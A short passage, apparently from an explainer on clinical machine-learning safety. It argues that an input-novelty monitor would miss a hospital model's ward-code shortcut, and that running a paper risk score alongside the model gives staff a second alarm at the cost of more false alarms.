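Most of these tools monitor a system while it runs rather than help validators find a shortcut beforehand. A monitor for unfamiliar input would probably miss the hospital's ward fault even after the renumbering, because every code would still be one the model had seen in training. The fixed braking rules are more useful to copy. The hospital could keep using the paper score alongside the model and call a nurse when either one raises an alarm. Staff would then have a second chance to notice a patient whose score the ward code had lowered to 45, but they would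 also get more false alarms.
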